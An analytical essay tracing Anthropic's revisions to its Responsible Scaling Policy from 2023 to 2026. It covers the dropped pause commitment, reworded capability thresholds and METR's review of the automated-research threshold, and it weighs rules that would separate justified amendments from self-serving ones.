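The 2023 policy matched levels of capability to sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If Anthropic could train a model before it could provide the required safeguards, it would pause training or delay release until they were ready. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

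Before first revising its policy in October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found several small breaches. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The revised policy extended the testing interval to six months and replaced tests fixed in advance with a general duty to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic kept its central promise. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the 2024 update as maintaining the "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

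Anthropic made two further changes in the spring of 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4. On 31 March, in version 2.1, it dropped its promise to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one. Anthropic now thought that dangerous capabilities didn't develop in distinct levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

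Version 2.2 followed on 14 May, eight days before the launch, and shortened the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The old version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and any employee a state had recruited. Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons advice came from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, which is more likely through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft by a few employees. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it at any time in the previous 20 months and instead made it a week before it first had to meet the standard.

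### What version 3.0 replaced

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling out this capability was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy that set the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the company's earlier promise as a commitment to reduce the risk from its models to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The new version drops this promise. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", though it still promises to delay in some circumstances that depend on its rivals.

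Anthropic's old policy required it to stop if a dangerous model lacked adequate safeguards, but the new one replaces that pause with public reporting and mainly requires Anthropic to explain why it is going ahead. Anthropic sets goals for its safety work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must acknowledge any model that poses significant risks, even if rivals' models make the added risk small.

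Outsiders can at least check the Roadmap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal of building an internal method for getting past the company's weapons filters. The method had to do this at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws in the filters. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027 and reported that it had finished on 6 October 2026. If it had failed, the policy would have required it to disclose the failure, but not to hold back any model.

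### A threshold rewritten and then met

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.2 was stricter because it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from models able to "significantly help threat actors", such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" such weapons require. A model that greatly helped a team but did not replace the world-class specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit could cross the old threshold but not the new one.

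The threshold for automated AI research changed twice. In February, a model met it if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 clarified that capabilities themselves had to improve twice as fast, which is a stricter requirement.

On 8 July, version 3.4 set out two ways to meet the threshold. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or the company would "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, plausibly because of AI. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9²). Anthropic added that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other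 factors kept the overall pace of progress steady.

A week later, the models may already have crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the models of 15 July and called this plausible, while agreeing that the catastrophic risk from them was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from the private version of Anthropic's report. In the policy's example, that would be a 76-fold gain instead of an 81-fold one. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

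The evidence left a lot of room for disagreement. METR warns in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, based on the public text, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the project and hadn't seen the redacted material.

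On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner, who quotes the filing, found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

Less than nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause. Version 2.1 also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, worded differently. If that threshold and the promise had still applied, Anthropic would have had to put adequate safeguards in place or stop once it judged the threshold crossed. Version 3.4 instead required it to pursue security research, keep logs of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment and submit its reports to outside review.

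UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* says Anthropic was considering another update to keep humans in control of frontier development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) says co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

### The reasons for the change

Anthropic found it much harder than it had expected to judge whether its models had crossed the thresholds it had set. Once its models passed most of the quick biology tests, those tests could no longer settle the question, so Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

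Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It could take precautions itself when it was unsure whether a model had crossed one, but "we can't rule it out" was a weak argument for asking everyone else to do the same. Governments had also moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

The safeguards for later levels also looked unachievable. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. The company could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. GovAI broadly agrees that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow,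 though it thinks the overall effect depends on how Anthropic implements the change and how other companies react.

Holden Karnofsky, who had described if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment, now works at Anthropic and argued for the rewrite. He was not there when it made the original promise, as thezvi notes. He thinks the old design created bad incentives, because staff knew that declaring a threshold crossed would trigger demanding requirements, which put pressure on their judgement of whether it had been crossed. He also thinks requirements written years earlier could divert safety work from where it would do the most good.

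Karnofsky says he always expected the policy to need more than small changes, because a new kind of risk management usually needs major redesign. In his view, its main purpose was to build agreement that would lead to regulation, not to make one company stop alone. In his Carnegie primer, he had suggested that early commitments include an escape clause in case a developer without similar commitments came close to building more capable models. He also thinks demanding too much could backfire, because political support for slowing AI has fallen far short of what he hoped.

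### What the critics object to

Some people had understood the promise as binding because Anthropic's employees told them it was. One critic recalls more than a dozen conversations in which staff compared the policy to the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast. When he complained that Anthropic was breaking a vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, they answered that the scaling policy was the explicit commitment he should hold the company to. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member used the same image in 2026 to describe what the new policy avoids.

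Critics also say that people relied on the promise when they chose jobs and made other important plans. Karnofsky accepts that this is probably partly true, but has seen few specific examples of who promised what and who relied on it. Such examples are hard to collect because people rarely record which part of a policy persuaded them to take a job.

Critics also object that Anthropic, as a leading AI company, helps create the political climate it gives as a reason. They argue that if competition was forcing Anthropic to give up a protection it thought valuable, it should have said so loudly and called for a general pause. Anthropic can reply that it has since proposed laws to limit the pace of AI. But Amodei still calls a pause both undesirable and infeasible, so the company never made the appeal these critics wanted.

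Some critics also pointed to a conflict of interest, because Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and their family stands to gain from the company's success. This is a good reason for someone else to check his arguments, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

The most serious objection is that a promise gives no assurance if the company drops it once it becomes expensive. Suppose a trigger requires a hold ten times. In six cases, the hold costs so little that the company would have held without the promise. In the other four, holding is expensive and the company would not have done it otherwise. If the company amends the policy in all four, the promise has changed nothing, but if it amends in only one, the promise has produced three extra holds.

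Anthropic's record falls between these. The promise led it to develop filters against weapons advice and to put its ASL-3 safeguards in place, which the company says it managed at a reasonable cost. It removed the promise when it foresaw requirements it might be unable to meet. This is a concern because more capable models tend to be both more dangerous and more profitable, so the holds that matter most may be the ones a company most wants to escape.

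### Whether the right to revise is an answer

Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy was always open to revision, and the texts support this. The 2023 version let the board approve changes after consulting the Trust. Anthropic also called its commitments an early best guess that would need frequent correction, so readers had reason to expect that some of it would change.

Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected most changes to the policy to be incremental, such as a new safety level or adjusted tests. The policy had a narrow exception for an emergency caused by a reckless rival. If Anthropic had intended to pause only if others did, it could have written that condition instead. In October 2024, after a year's experience with the policy, Anthropic rewrote much of it and chose to repeat the promise to pause.

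The reports of what employees said are weaker evidence, because they rest largely on one person's memory of private conversations. A defender of the old policy says he had claimed that the text was clear about when Anthropic would pause, not that Anthropic would never change it. That may be an accurate account of his position, but someone deciding whether to trust the company needed to know both when the text required a pause and whether Anthropic might change it.

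Anthropic appears to have broken no rule about amendments, but its right to revise the policy doesn't fully answer its critics. Although that right is a good defence of changing a test or moving a threshold, it does little to justify removing the pause itself, which most readers took to be the point of the policy. Anthropic deserves some credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, as Mowshowitz acknowledges on thezvi.

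### Comparing the rules for amendment

A good amendment rule lets a company correct a badly drawn threshold, such as one that holds back harmless models, but stops it from weakening or dropping a sound threshold that is about to hold back a profitable model. Such a rule is hard to design because a company that wants to get around a sound threshold has an incentive to claim that it is badly drawn.

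| Rule | If the threshold is badly drawn | If a sound threshold is about to bind | Does it separate the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free revision with a public log | The company corrects it at once | The company can drop it at once | No, though readers can judge later |
| Notice period | Harmless models may have to wait | It stays in force unless the company gave notice early | Only if the company is taken by surprise |
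| Outside approval | The approver allows the change if the evidence is good | The approver can refuse | Yes, if the approver is independent and well informed |
| Easy tightening, slow loosening | Quick to fix if too lax, slow if too strict | Slow to escape | By direction, not by reason |
| Fixed review dates | The company corrects it at the next review | It stays in force unless a review comes first | Partly, since the company can't choose the moment |
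| Automatic expiry | It lapses if nobody renews it | It lapses if nobody renews it | No |

Anthropic can revise its policy freely and records the changes in a public log. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose a change, the board approves it in consultation with the Trust, and the company publishes the new text no later than the day it takes effect. Readers are therefore not guaranteed advance notice. California's law is even looser, because it lets a developer publish some changes after they take effect. The log's accuracy also depends on how carefully the company keeps it. A spokesperson said Anthropic's promise about ASL-4 tests ended in October 2024, but the changelog lists the change under March 2025.

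A notice period gives outsiders time to object before a company changes or withdraws a commitment. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave with three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, but after talks with the United States it suspended its withdrawal one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. When it announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, it claimed that it had only one day of notice left to serve. A company's rule should therefore make notice lapse if the company doesn't act on it, so that a later withdrawal requires a new notice period in full.

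The main weakness of a notice period is that a company can often see a threshold coming. If Anthropic had needed to give six months' notice of version 3.0, the old promise would have lasted until late August 2026. That would have covered 15 July, when METR thinks the company may have crossed the research threshold, but not the company's own determination in November. The two-year delay Kydland and Prescott suggested would have covered both, but in AI two years is a long time to keep a bad threshold.

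Of these rules, only outside approval requires somebody to examine the reason for a change. Suppose that 70 percent of proposals to loosen a threshold just before it binds are attempts to escape it. An approver who accepts 90 percent of honest proposals and 20 percent of evasive ones would accept 41 in every 100. Of those 41, 14 would be evasive, or 34 percent, compared with 70 percent of all proposals. An approver who depended on the company for money or information would do worse.

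British gambling rules make it easier to tighten a limit than to loosen it. A customer who lowers her deposit limit gets the new limit as soon as practicable, but one who raises it must wait at least 24 hours and then confirm the increase. The delay helps a person whose judgement will be better the next day, but a company under commercial pressure may need a delay of months, and the pressure could still be there afterwards.

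The company would also need a way to tell whether a change loosens or tightens a commitment. It could treat a change as loosening, whatever the company calls it, if any plausible model would trigger the old wording but not the new. By this test, Anthropic loosened its weapons threshold in May 2026, because a very helpful model that can't replace a specialist might no longer trigger it. A change that is looser in one respect and stricter in another would also have to wait, unless the company could adopt the stricter part separately.

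With fixed review dates, the company can change a threshold only on those dates. If reviews happen every six months, a badly drawn threshold stays in place for an average of three months after someone notices the problem. If the company realizes two months ahead that it will cross a sound threshold, there is a one in three chance that a review will fall within those two months and let it weaken the threshold first. The company could raise that chance by delaying a test until after the review, so the rule would also need to fix test dates.

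Automatic expiry forces a company to reconsider old rules, but it also lets a rule lapse without anyone having to defend dropping it. The company could avoid this by having a stricter rule take over unless the board renews the existing one and publishes its reasons. People who wanted a more lenient rule would then have to argue for it in public.

A company can make most of these rules better at separating justified changes from self-serving ones by keeping the old threshold for any model it has already trained or started to train. Correcting a badly drawn threshold would still help with every later model, but a company that only wanted to release the model it had waiting would gain nothing from the change. A company might still gain if it expected its safeguards to be late for the next model too. Keeping the old threshold would also sometimes hold back a harmless model, though an outside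 approver could make exceptions.

### Signs of learning and signs of evasion

Whether the reason for a revision is new is more informative than the revision's date, because a careful company and an evasive one might both revise a commitment as they approach a threshold. Anthropic learned between 2023 and 2026 that its biology tests couldn't settle whether a model was dangerous, and it could hardly have known this before running them. But it already knew in 2023 that a rival might race ahead, since it wrote an exception for that case. Revising the commitment because the tests were ambiguous therefore looks more like learning than revising it because of competitors.

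The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* points out that Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy on the same day that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use. The shared date is weak evidence that the two events are connected, because the limits on military use are in a different policy.

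| Version | Timing | Direction | What took the place of the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | After a missed testing deadline | Looser on testing | A duty to show that models are well below each threshold |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Eight days before ASL-3 first applied | Looser | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Two weeks after Anthropic said a threshold was getting hard to rule out | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure | The Roadmap and Risk Reports |
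| 3.2, April 2026 | No threshold at issue | Stricter | New powers for the Trust |
| 3.4, July 2026 | About four months before Anthropic declared the threshold met | Mixed | A more detailed definition |

Several revisions show more clearly than one whether a company is loosening or tightening its commitments. A company that is learning should sometimes find that its rules were too lax, and some of its changes should then restrict it more. Some of Anthropic's changes made its oversight stricter, but most of its changes to thresholds and required safeguards made them easier to satisfy. Version 3.4 is a partial exception. About four months later, Anthropic declared the new research threshold met, based on its overall pace and what it expected from future models. A company trying to avoid the threshold could have waited for stronger evidence from its current models. By then, however, meeting the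 threshold no longer required a general pause.

A substitute is stronger if it is in force on the day the old rule ends and can stop a release. Anthropic published its Roadmap and first Risk Report with version 3.0, so there was no gap, but neither document can stop a release without a new decision by management. In November, Amodei said of the company's new voluntary steps, which include the 14-day waiting period, that "we hope to formalize" them "over time". Until the company adds them to the policy, it can drop them without amending the policy.

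It also matters who approved the change and what they stood to gain. At Anthropic, the people who run the company propose amendments, and the trustees, who have no financial stake in it, only have a right to be consulted. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether it was right to change them. Anthropic could publish the trustees' advice with each amendment so that readers would know if the trustees had objected.
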